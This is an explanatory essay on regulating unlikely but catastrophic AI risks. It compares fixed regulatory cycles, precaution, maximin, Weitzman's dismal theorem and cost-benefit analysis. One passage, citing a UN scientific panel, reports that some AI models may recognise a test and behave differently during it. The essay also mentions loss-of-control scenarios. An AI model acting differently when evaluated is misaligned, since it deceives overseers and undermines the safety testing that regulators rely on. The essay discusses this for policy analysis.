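# Governing unlikely but catastrophic AI risks in advance, and why fixed regulatory cycles fall behind

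## What counts as a rare catastrophic risk, and how rules are made and revised

Some of the harms that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause are unlikely in any one year, but so large or hard to undo that no society would want to learn about them from experience. Experts worry, for example, that someone could engineer a pandemic with an AI system's help, or that people could lose control of the systems themselves. Governing such a risk in advance means placing limits, tests or duties on developers before the harm has occurred. Governments usually do that through law. A legislature passes a statute, an agency fills in the details, and several years may pass before anyone has to review the result. But frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, changes within months.

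Not everyone accepts that the risk is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 government summit, found that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts call it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it would be. The 2025 edition noted that some considered it likely to happen within several years. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the review, said in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The lack of a guarantee is compatible with either a low or a high probability, so his remark does little to settle how likely such harm is. Low likelihood is therefore an assumption, and it makes early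 action harder to argue for, because few people would need persuading to prepare for a catastrophe that experts agreed was coming.

### Risk, tails and uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected loss. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year without fail, while another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100 million. The expected yearly deaths are:

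- steady hazard: 1 × 100 = 100
- rare hazard: 0.000001 × 100,000,000 = 100

The two hazards have the same expected death toll. After fifty years, the steady one has killed 5,000 people and left fifty years of records to study, while there is a probability of about 99.995 percent that the rare one has killed nobody. If the rare hazard's true chance were ten times higher, at one in 100,000, its expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, but the probability of fifty quiet years would still be about 99.95 percent. Nobody could tell from those quiet years which estimate of the hazard's chance was right.

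Definitions of "catastrophic" differ in how severe a harm must be. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reserves the word for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Covid-19, with an estimated 22 million deaths at the time, is near the bottom of that range. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The European Union's AI Act gives no number and instead refers to "systemic risk", which, in the wording quoted by Bengio and colleagues, is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has "a significant impact". The scholarly threshold is several hundred thousand times the Californian one. People who want to regulate catastrophic AI risk may therefore have quite different events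 in mind. The evidence for those events also differs, because there is a long record of industrial accidents that killed fifty people, but no technological accident has killed tens of millions.

Phillips-Robins also separates catastrophic risks from existential ones, which threaten human extinction, but analyses the two together because policies against one usually help against the other.

A tail risk is a risk from the rare, extreme end of the range of possible outcomes. The name comes from the shape of a probability curve, which trails off at its ends, quickly if the tails are thin and slowly if they are fat. Adult height has thin tails, so the tallest person in a city hardly changes the average. Deaths from pandemics have fat tails. A handful of outbreaks account for most of the total, so an average from ordinary years leaves out most of the deaths. Phillips-Robins favours quantitative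 cost-benefit analysis but warns policymakers against relying on the numbers alone when tails are fat.

Multiplying also requires a probability. Deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, means that nobody can give a well-grounded one. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later. Milton Friedman rejected the category, arguing that people who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one. A commuter who boards the subway, for example, has in effect judged the chance of a terrorist attack that day to be negligible. Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman because a regulator, like a pedestrian at a crossing, cannot avoid deciding. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the probability behind the decision is sound, which is the harder problem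 with AI.

A harm of any size is irreversible when no later effort can restore what people lost. A flood may wreck a province that recovers within a decade. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is much less dramatic, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Their definition of loss of control includes irreversibility or something close to it, since regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

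### What the usual remedies take for granted

Societies deal with many dangers after the fact, and this mostly works. A lawsuit needs a surviving claimant, a functioning court and a defendant who can pay. When harms are very large, the defendant's ability to pay is the first of these to fail. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $50 billion of damage or a hundred times as much, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no added reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Insurers set premiums from past claims and rely on most customers having no claim in a given year, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past claims to draw on and may affect all their customers at once.

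Rules that follow accidents have the best reputation of these remedies, largely because of aviation. After a crash, investigators find the part that failed and regulators order every airline to replace it. A crash that killed two hundred people makes millions of later passengers safer. But this works only if the accident is small relative to the society that learns from it, investigators can identify the cause, and regulators have time to act before the next accident.

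In its strict form, this argument covers only harms that end a society or that nobody can reverse. The world survived Covid-19 and learned something from it. People could still learn from a disaster on that scale, so the objection to learning afterwards is the harm suffered first. They might also learn the same lesson, with less harm, from smaller accidents that come earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists and other experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, points to databases of AI incidents at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and compares them with established practice in other high-consequence industries. How reliable such records are as a guide to catastrophe depends on whether smaller accidents would precede one.

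### From statute to scheduled review

The alternative is to make rules beforehand. In a fixed regulatory cycle, governments make and review rules on dates that lawmakers set in advance, regardless of how the technology changes in the meantime. The cycle begins with a statute in which the legislature states a broad aim, such as requiring developers to manage serious risks, and usually gives an agency the power to work out what that means.

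Getting this far is hard for a rare risk. Phillips-Robins collects several explanations: people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced, everyone would prefer that somebody else paid for prevention, and voters seldom reward a politician for averting a disaster half a century away. Agencies do little to make up for this on their own initiative. Congress explicitly demanded about a third of US federal regulations, and most of the rest are routine updates of older ones. In 2022, Phillips-Robins knew of no public regulatory assessment that tried to estimate the value of regulating hostile or misaligned AI.

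The agency then writes the detailed rules, which set out which companies the duty covers, what they must test and what they must report. In the United States, it normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, weighs the costs and benefits of important rules and then issues a final text, which opponents can challenge in court. The final rule often leaves the measurable requirements to technical standards, which committees of engineers and company representatives write, frequently outside government. For example, a rule may require adequate cybersecurity, while a standard sets out the tests that would demonstrate it. Once companies have had time to comply, officials enforce the rule by requesting documents, inspecting, ordering changes and imposing fines, and courts settle what the disputed words mean. Finally, a review falls due, often several years after the statute, and any resulting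 change has to go back through some or all of the same stages.

The stages can overlap a little, but they mostly have to happen one after another. If a rule is due for review after five years and developers release a new generation of models every six months, ten generations will come out before anyone has to reconsider the rule.

Even a review that happens on time can cause trouble. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, give an example from American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress set requirements for states that grew stricter the further their air fell short of the existing ozone standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years, but Congress had not written the rest of the statute to adjust when the standard changed. In 1997 the agency changed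 both the standard's level and the way of measuring it, and the scale of requirements no longer made sense. Years of litigation and revision followed.

Fixed dates help make law predictable, which matters to a company that is planning a data centre or a product and wants to know which rules will apply at launch. Marchant and colleagues list mandatory periodic reviews among the remedies for outdated law, along with sunset clauses, which make a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. Reviewing a statute every five years is better than never reviewing it. The objection to fixed cycles for AI is that the interval doesn't depend on how much the technology has changed.

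### Three accounts of why rules come late

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, gave the classic account of why technology is hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and change has become slow and expensive. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this Collingridge dilemma as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. A philosophical reconstruction, *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, finds that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to steer, and questions whether these three assumptions still hold for science and technology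 today. Collingridge advised proceeding in small steps and preferring designs that people can correct cheaply, so that they learn quickly from mistakes while the mistakes are still minor. Frontier AI only partly fits the dilemma, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it long after launch, although by then its customers may depend on it.

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was already complaining of this gap in 1986. The "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University later established the name and produced a 2011 volume on emerging technologies. In that volume, Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing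 down. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others get no meaningful oversight. The evidence for acceleration came from fields such as computing and DNA sequencing, well before today's AI. The evidence that law is slowing is more contested, and Marchant acknowledged that scholars disagree about how much harder American rulemaking has become, and why.

Bengio and colleagues coined the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem policymakers face because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives a modest example of this speed: students' use of AI to cheat went from negligible to widespread within a year.

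In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that policymakers need evidence in order to decide, but by the time it exists the moment for deciding may have passed. Bengio and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, acting too early. The panel explains that evidence is slow to come because developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely choose which results government experts see. Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Still, the panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and recommends tests that are harder to game, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release. Its own schedule is a compromise between waiting for evidence and reporting in time. It has an annual report due for a meeting in May 2027 and plans short briefs on fast-moving issues in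 between.

These accounts overlap, and writers often conflate them, but they call for different remedies. If a parliament could pass a well-drafted law overnight, the pacing problem would disappear, but its members would still not know what to put in the law. If they could forecast every harm perfectly but took six years to act, they could still be too late. Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma are harder to distinguish. Collingridge was concerned with technologies that become harder to change as people come to depend on them. The evidence dilemma would remain even for a technology that people could easily change at any time, if the harm came quickly and was irreversible.

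There are four main positions on what to do. Supporters of precaution hold that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone knows how likely it is. Advocates of cost-benefit analysis would treat extreme risks like other policy problems and compare a rule's expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money. Others would wait for better evidence before restricting AI, and meanwhile build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Supporters of adaptive regulation want rules that change as evidence arrives, for example through if-then requirements that take effect automatically once a model shows a specified dangerous capability.

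## The case for precaution before any harm occurs

The first of the four positions, precaution, is usually called the precautionary principle. Its supporters disagree about how much a serious but unproven danger can justify, and especially about which side should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Weak, strong and catastrophic forms

Supporters of the weak form hold only that lack of proof does not excuse inaction, so a government may act against a suspected danger even if scientists have not settled whether it is real. Few people object to this, partly because it commits them to little. The philosopher Steve Clarke, in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, argues that weak versions do not differ in any important way from cost-benefit analysis. A regulator who weighs costs and benefits can also count unproven harms.

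The strong form, as the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) describes it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires governments to regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. If a developer tests a new AI model and the results are inconclusive, the strong form keeps the model off the market, while the weak form lets the government choose whether to block it.

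Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but has defended a narrower one. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that governments should guard against the worst case wherever a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes underrate very large losses, politicians may put off paying for benefits that come much later, and nobody can assign a probability to some dangers. Careful calculation and some political courage would address the first two problems without a special principle. Only the third gives a reason to use a method other than multiplying probability by harm. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he added a principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later.

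### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is the best-known method of choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives two examples from Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He borrowed the first from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner.

| Example | Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner | A | Receive $100 | Be shot |
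| Gardiner | B | Receive $50 | Receive a slap on the wrist |
| Sunstein | Allow a new technology | Net gain of $2 billion a year | Net loss of $10 million |
| Sunstein | Ban it | No gain | No loss |

Anyone following maximin looks only at the last column, so they pick B in one example and ban the technology in the other. Picking B seems wise, but the ban seems foolish because it gives up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid a loss that would barely affect a rich country. The chooser knows equally little about the probabilities in both examples, so the difference must lie in the stakes.

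John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made maximin famous, thought it reasonable only under three conditions. The chooser must be unable to assign probabilities, or be extremely unsure of them. The chooser must also care very little about any gain beyond what maximin guarantees. Finally, the rejected options must have outcomes that, in Rawls's words, "one can hardly accept". Gardiner's example fits, since an extra $50 matters little to someone who may be shot. In 2006 Gardiner applied these conditions to regulation and added that the threat must be credible. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. Sunstein observes that the crops now look like a badly dated example, as does nuclear power, which the social theorist Jon Elster had put forward in 1983. Accepting the logic of maximin evidently doesn't prevent people from applying it to the wrong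 technology.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, applied maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He was answering the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who had argued that the state should not restrict people based on predictions that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact figures, and that this principle would invalidate much existing law. He argued that because AI's path is uncertain and most experts in the field see a substantial risk of catastrophe, regulation that meaningfully reduces the risk is better than waiting for precise numbers. He described SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction.

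Tokson's argument about consistency is good, but his use of maximin is less secure. He also cites a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more, and he argues that experts can estimate such chances from precedent. If 10 percent is even roughly right, nobody needs maximin, because a tenth of the human population is already an enormous expected loss. If the figure is worthless, maximin could apply, but the survey is no longer evidence that the risk is substantial. A position between these two is more defensible. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases in which people know only that a probability falls within a range, such as between 1 and 5 percent. A regulator who trusted the lower bound of 1 percent could act on that alone.

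Whether AI meets Rawls's condition about gains depends on the policy being considered. Most people care a great deal about the medicines and income that AI might bring, so a ban on advanced systems would deprive them of something they value. Requiring tests before a model's release might delay it by a few weeks and use a small part of the budget. The maximin case for testing is therefore much stronger than the case for a ban, even though the feared catastrophe is the same.

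### What it costs to remove the worst case

Sunstein writes that if people could remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, they might as well pay the dollar. Maximin is right in that situation, but trivial. His main objection concerns the ordinary situation, in which precautions are expensive.

Removing the worst case can impose heavy burdens and create new risks. To eliminate the worst pandemic scenarios, a government might have to order everyone to stay at home indefinitely. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst AI scenarios would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He argues that regulators should look at the best cases too, since some of them "may promise miracles". A precaution can also create risks whose probability nobody knows. If one country stopped its most careful developers, for example, less careful ones elsewhere might take the lead,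 and maximin would then require comparing two catastrophes.

Sunstein also imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. Removing any one of them is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it will spend its money on the catastrophes first, and removing even one may leave nothing for the very bad outcomes that are almost certain to happen.

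Sunstein defends maximin against one long-standing criticism from economists, that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. He thinks this criticism fails under deep uncertainty because it presupposes the probabilities that are missing, though some economists deny that they are ever missing. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He notes that in experiments on dividing up goods, most people choose the highest average subject to a minimum that nobody may fall below, and he finds a similar approach to risk plausible.

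Although he is a critic of precaution, he concludes that "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures" when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as one of the possible cases. He thinks regulators rarely face complete ignorance of probabilities, but that they sometimes do. Much then depends on whether waiting is imprudent, which people may dispute even if they agree about everything else.

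### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Maximin does without probabilities, but the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a precautionary conclusion using them. Economists can usually leave the most extreme outcomes out of a conventional cost-benefit analysis, because their tiny probabilities make them a small part of the total. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that this shortcut can fail completely.

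Whether the expected loss is finite depends on whether the probabilities shrink faster than the harms grow. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on without end, each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the chances of those same losses are instead 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, and so on, they add 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the total stays below 0.112 however far the series continues.

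Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes they do not. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody knows the scale of the danger. With climate change, the main unknown is how much warming will follow from a given rise in greenhouse gases, and scientists have to infer this from limited data.
2. Not knowing the scale makes the tail fatter. If economists knew how widely outcomes were spread, a thin-tailed bell curve might describe them. Since they have to estimate the spread, they must average over many bell curves, including some very wide ones, and the resulting curve has fat tails. More data helps, but no finite amount makes the tails thin, because extreme events hardly ever appear in the data.
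3. Losses hurt more as people get poorer. Weitzman used a standard formula in which an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C^η to someone who consumes C. If η is 2, people reduced to a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now.
4. The harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Let y be the size of the fall in consumption on a logarithmic scale. The probability shrinks like 1/y^m, where m is larger the more people know, while the harm grows like e^(ηy). An exponential eventually overtakes any power, whatever the value of m, so the total is infinite.

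Strictly speaking, the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite.

Weitzman knew that no society would pay an infinite price to avoid a catastrophe, so he put a floor under consumption. He based its level on the price a society places on its own survival, which is analogous to the "value of a statistical life" that economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. For an individual, that value is roughly 100 times yearly consumption, and Weitzman supposed it might be much higher for a civilisation. With a price of 1,000 times yearly consumption and η at 2, he calculated that people would give up about 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. With a price of 100 times, the same formula gives 33 percent. Nobody knows the right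 price for a civilisation, so Weitzman thought that capping the losses did not solve the problem. The result is finite but still large, and it depends mostly on where the economist sets the cap.

He called the result a "generalized precautionary principle" and worried that it might "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He did not claim to know how much extra caution it justified.

### Nordhaus's reply, and what survives it

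William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He illustrated the point in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with planners who must decide how close to an earthquake fault people can build. If they prepare for the worst earthquake in a century, they might forbid building within 100 metres. As they consider rarer earthquakes, the safe distance may soon level off. Under the dismal theorem, it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, so there is no best policy.

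According to Nordhaus, that happens only under two special assumptions. The first is that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. He finds this unrealistic, because societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive. The second is that the tail is fat enough. Weitzman applied the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption. Nordhaus shows that if it applies to consumption itself, the total is infinite only when η is at least one more than the exponent describing how quickly the tail falls away. To estimate that exponent, he collected output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half surprisingly often, in 1.1 percent of country-years, but he estimated the exponent at about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. Even the lower figure would require an η of about 3.4, well above Weitzman's 2.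 For warming, Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for an upper limit of around 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and the theorem does not apply if there is a firm upper limit.

His objection to infinite harm applies to any catastrophe, including one caused by AI. The data are harder to apply, because AI has no equivalent of ice cores. When one country's economy collapses, others can still trade with it and send aid, so such a collapse is a poor guide to a disaster that strikes everyone. Even for climate, the evidence only partly supports him. *Testing the dismal theorem*, a statistical study of estimates of the damage from carbon emissions, found that two of three widely used economic models did not support the theorem, while the third did when future losses were given nearly as much weight as present ones. Earlier published estimates, taken together, gave the theorem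 qualified support.

Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's proof contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, then those outcomes, however terrible, make no difference to the choice between policies. A regulator therefore needs some reason to believe that a rule would reduce the danger, as well as evidence that the danger exists.

Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their dispute suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his "simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus agreed that tail events are sometimes extremely important and that analysts must take great care to include them. So the infinite loss does not hold in general, but analysts who leave out extreme outcomes still have to explain why that is safe. This strengthens the case for precaution, although regulators cannot use it to work out how much to spend.

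Weitzman thought the problem was most serious where people have little data and no prior reason to believe that the damage is limited. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck, and genetically modified crops worried him less because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. In 2009 he listed "runaway computer systems" among other nightmare scenarios but felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted this might be little more than raw intuition. By his test, AI now looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency and no accepted argument that the damage is limited.

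### Why AI developers might have to prove safety

The case for regulation depends on whether AI developers have enough reason to prevent catastrophes themselves. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, argued that they do not. AI companies are under pressure to outdo each other's systems, and most of the harm from a society-wide disaster would fall on other people. Only about 2 percent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety, he noted. Kolt called large-scale harms from unsafe AI "algorithmic black swans", extending the writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. In one of his examples, attackers exploit a flaw in AI systems that control aviation, cause a disaster on the scale of 9/11 or worse, and set off a war. No compensation could make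 up for that, so the only sensible course is to prevent it.

Kolt argues that regulators can prepare for harms that are unpredictable by definition, since experts in public health and finance already prepare for events without precedent. A health ministry can stockpile masks without knowing which virus is coming. He recommends a varied set of rules that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, continual trials of new ones, and cost-benefit analyses that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He rejects putting safety above everything else, partly because heavy restrictions could slow work on making AI safer. His very broad category of harms includes political polarisation and the gradual manipulation of social values, which are serious concerns but would not count as catastrophes under a threshold based on deaths or damage. The argument about incentives applies to all of these harms, but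 the argument from irreversibility applies only to some.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, many of them prominent in AI, concluded more specifically that developers of frontier AI should carry the burden of proof. They based the proposal on a weakness of safety tests. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping to build a weapon, but it cannot reliably show that the ability is absent, because a model that fails a task today may succeed in a slightly different setting or after someone has improved it. Inconclusive results will therefore be common, and after each one the model can go ahead if the government has to prove that it is dangerous, but must wait if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

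The developer would meet the burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the possible hazards, describes the safeguards and supports each claim with evidence that others could disprove. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write them. Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to do this work themselves, whereas developers know their own systems. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and outside auditors to examine the argument, and hold developers liable if their claims proved false. The strictest scrutiny would apply only to the few most powerful systems, and small, predictable models would be largely exempt. The arrangement could also appeal to people who doubt that AI will become very powerful, because if they are right, developers will have little trouble showing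 that their weak systems are safe.

Safety is hardest to demonstrate for the strongest AI systems. Engineers can make a convincing safety case for an aircraft because they understand how wings fail. Bengio and colleagues describe rigorous risk assessment for frontier AI as an unsolved problem, and say that reliably safe AI will need research breakthroughs. If no developer can make a convincing safety case, requiring one amounts to a ban. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this, since they want governments to be ready to halt development until adequate protections exist. The rule's strictness in practice would depend on how much risk is acceptable, and a limit of one in a thousand would produce a very different industry from a limit of one in a billion. They also hold that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, but they infer this from the scale of the risks and don't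 estimate the consequences of either.

### Does precaution forbid itself?

The most famous objection to the strong precautionary principle is that nobody can obey it. Sunstein called it "literally paralyzing" in 2003, because inaction, strict regulation and everything in between all carry risks. If a regulator holds back an AI system that might speed up drug discovery, for example, patients could die during the delay. If every source of possible harm must be proved safe, the regulator must also prove that the delay is safe, which it cannot do. Clarke considered three lines of reply to this paradox and found them all unsatisfactory.

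Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defended the principle as a framework for deciding who must prove what. He argued that it makes clear to companies that they must research the risks of their products. This avoids much of the paradox, because the duty to gather evidence applies only to companies, and regulators do not have to apply it to the regulation itself. But it does not explain why the dangers of a new product should count for more than the dangers of doing without it.

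A threshold for catastrophic harm is part of the reason a precautionary rule would not forbid most precautions. Many people may die if a drug arrives a year late, and a regulator should count those deaths, but the delay does not threaten a whole society as a runaway pandemic might. The exception is a precaution against a technology that might itself prevent a catastrophe, as AI might by helping scientists stop the next pandemic. Weitzman raised the same problem about nuclear power and geoengineering, which could limit climate change but carry small chances of catastrophe themselves. In such cases, a regulator has to compare the possible catastrophes on both sides as well as the evidence allows.

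### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The other objection is that precaution leaves people open to a kind of extortion. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to kill a billion people with magical powers if he refuses. The man thinks the threat is almost certainly false. But if he multiplies even a tiny probability by enough deaths, the expected loss exceeds the value of his wallet. If he lowers the probability, the stranger can name a larger number. Someone who always acts on this calculation will therefore hand over the wallet to anyone who makes a large enough threat.

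Nordhaus found the same flaw in Weitzman's formula. He imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula, people would pay that amount however small the chance of a collision, even if it were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

Gardiner proposed ignoring threats that are not credible. This works against the mugger, but Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has in effect judged its probability. Weitzman objected to treating probabilities below a cut-off as zero, because the choice of cut-off is arbitrary. Both criticisms are fair, so precaution needs at least rough estimates of likelihood.

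Another response is to limit the harm that counts. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing them all has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year, which would justify a good deal of regulation. At one chance in a trillion, the expected toll is less than one death in a century, too few to justify spending much. When the harm is finite, a small enough probability makes the expected toll negligible. Some philosophers also count all the people who might live in the future, which could multiply the stakes enormously and revive the mugger's argument. The case for precaution about AI is less exposed to this objection if it rests on harm to people alive now.

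Another, simpler difference between AI and the mugger's threat is that the mugger offers no evidence and never will, while experts who disagree about AI can point to how real systems behave. Some of them think the danger is far from tiny, and others think it implausible. If the true probability were one in a trillion, the objection would succeed and special precautions against an AI catastrophe would waste money, but nobody has shown that it is anywhere near that low.

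## The case for weighing costs and benefits, even of extreme risks

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis often agree with supporters of precaution that governments neglect rare catastrophes, but they see no need for a special rule for them. A regulator can compare the expected loss from a disaster with the cost of preventing it. In their view, this comparison already justifies serious spending on extreme risks and indicates roughly how much to spend. Phillips-Robins made this case for American agencies in 2022, and economists have since applied similar reasoning to AI.

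### How rare disasters escape analysis

Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rulemaking since 1981, as Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains. Before an agency can issue a significant rule, its analysis must be reviewed by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-4 is the standard guide to writing these analyses. Agencies compare the rule with its alternatives, put a money value on gains and losses where they can, and discount those that arrive in later years, usually at 3 and 7 percent a year. Preventing $100 of damage fifty years from now therefore counts as about $23 today at the lower rate and little more than $3 at the higher one.

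OMB replaced the original 2003 circular with a new version in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB withdrew that version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one. When nobody can quantify the probabilities, agencies following the 2003 text should describe and discuss scenarios in words, but the text does not direct them to more rigorous methods. LawAI (2023), a research institute, had asked OMB to cover catastrophic and existential risks in the new version and to say more about irreversible outcomes. Any changes OMB made in response to such requests lapsed when it withdrew that version. Agencies still have a basic duty to weigh costs and benefits. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reported that two tax specialists were still arguing for an exemption from that duty in November 2026.

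A better circular would not be enough, because agencies use it only after deciding to propose a rule. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a companion to Phillips-Robins's essay, attributes the neglect of catastrophes mainly to this procedure. OIRA reacts to proposals and has little influence over what agencies propose, which depends largely on law and politics. Phillips-Robins adds that the White House's formal tools for setting priorities, such as annual planning meetings, have become routine. An agency can therefore go years without regulating AI or having to estimate what its inaction might cost.

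Phillips-Robins therefore made three proposals:

- **An amendment to Circular A-4.** Agencies would estimate extreme risks in numbers as far as possible, and justify their decisions in words as well.
- **A set of principles for all departments.** Officials would keep a register of relevant catastrophic risks and look for ways to reduce them, even when no rule was under discussion.
- **An executive order.** Each relevant agency would send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the probability and size of each threat, the uncertainties, and possible action by the agency or Congress.

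The yearly plan addresses the procedural problem most directly, because an agency would have to report even on a danger it did not intend to regulate, though it could still do nothing afterwards.

### Can officials avoid naming a probability?

Weighing costs and benefits requires a probability, which is hard to estimate for something that has never happened. Phillips-Robins relies on Friedman's reply that anyone who makes a decision has in effect assigned one. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. An official who adopts the rule acts as if the disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening, and one who rejects it acts as if the chance is lower, even if neither names a figure.

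A related argument, the Dutch book, concerns bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a "disaster ticket" pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2035, and a "safety ticket" pays $100 if it does not. An official who considers the tickets separately is willing to pay $20 for the first and $90 for the second, so a bookmaker sells the official both for $110. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the official gets back $100 and loses $10 either way. If the official were instead willing to sell the tickets for $5 and $85, the bookmaker could buy both for $90 and collect $100. The official can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 100 percent.

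People can also protect themselves by refusing to bet. An official might buy the disaster ticket only for less than $1 and sell it only for more than $20. No bookmaker could exploit that, even though the official has no single probability in mind. Phillips-Robins acknowledges that many commentators find it far-fetched to expect a rational person to take one side of every bet, but argues that policymakers cannot refuse, because doing nothing is also a bet and society is harmed if they choose badly.

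This shows that officials must choose, but not that they need an exact number. The decision about the $1 billion rule reveals only whether the official treats the risk as above or below 1 percent. Consistent prices can also be badly wrong. Someone who prices the tickets at $1 and $99 is as safe from the bookmaker as someone who prices both at $50.

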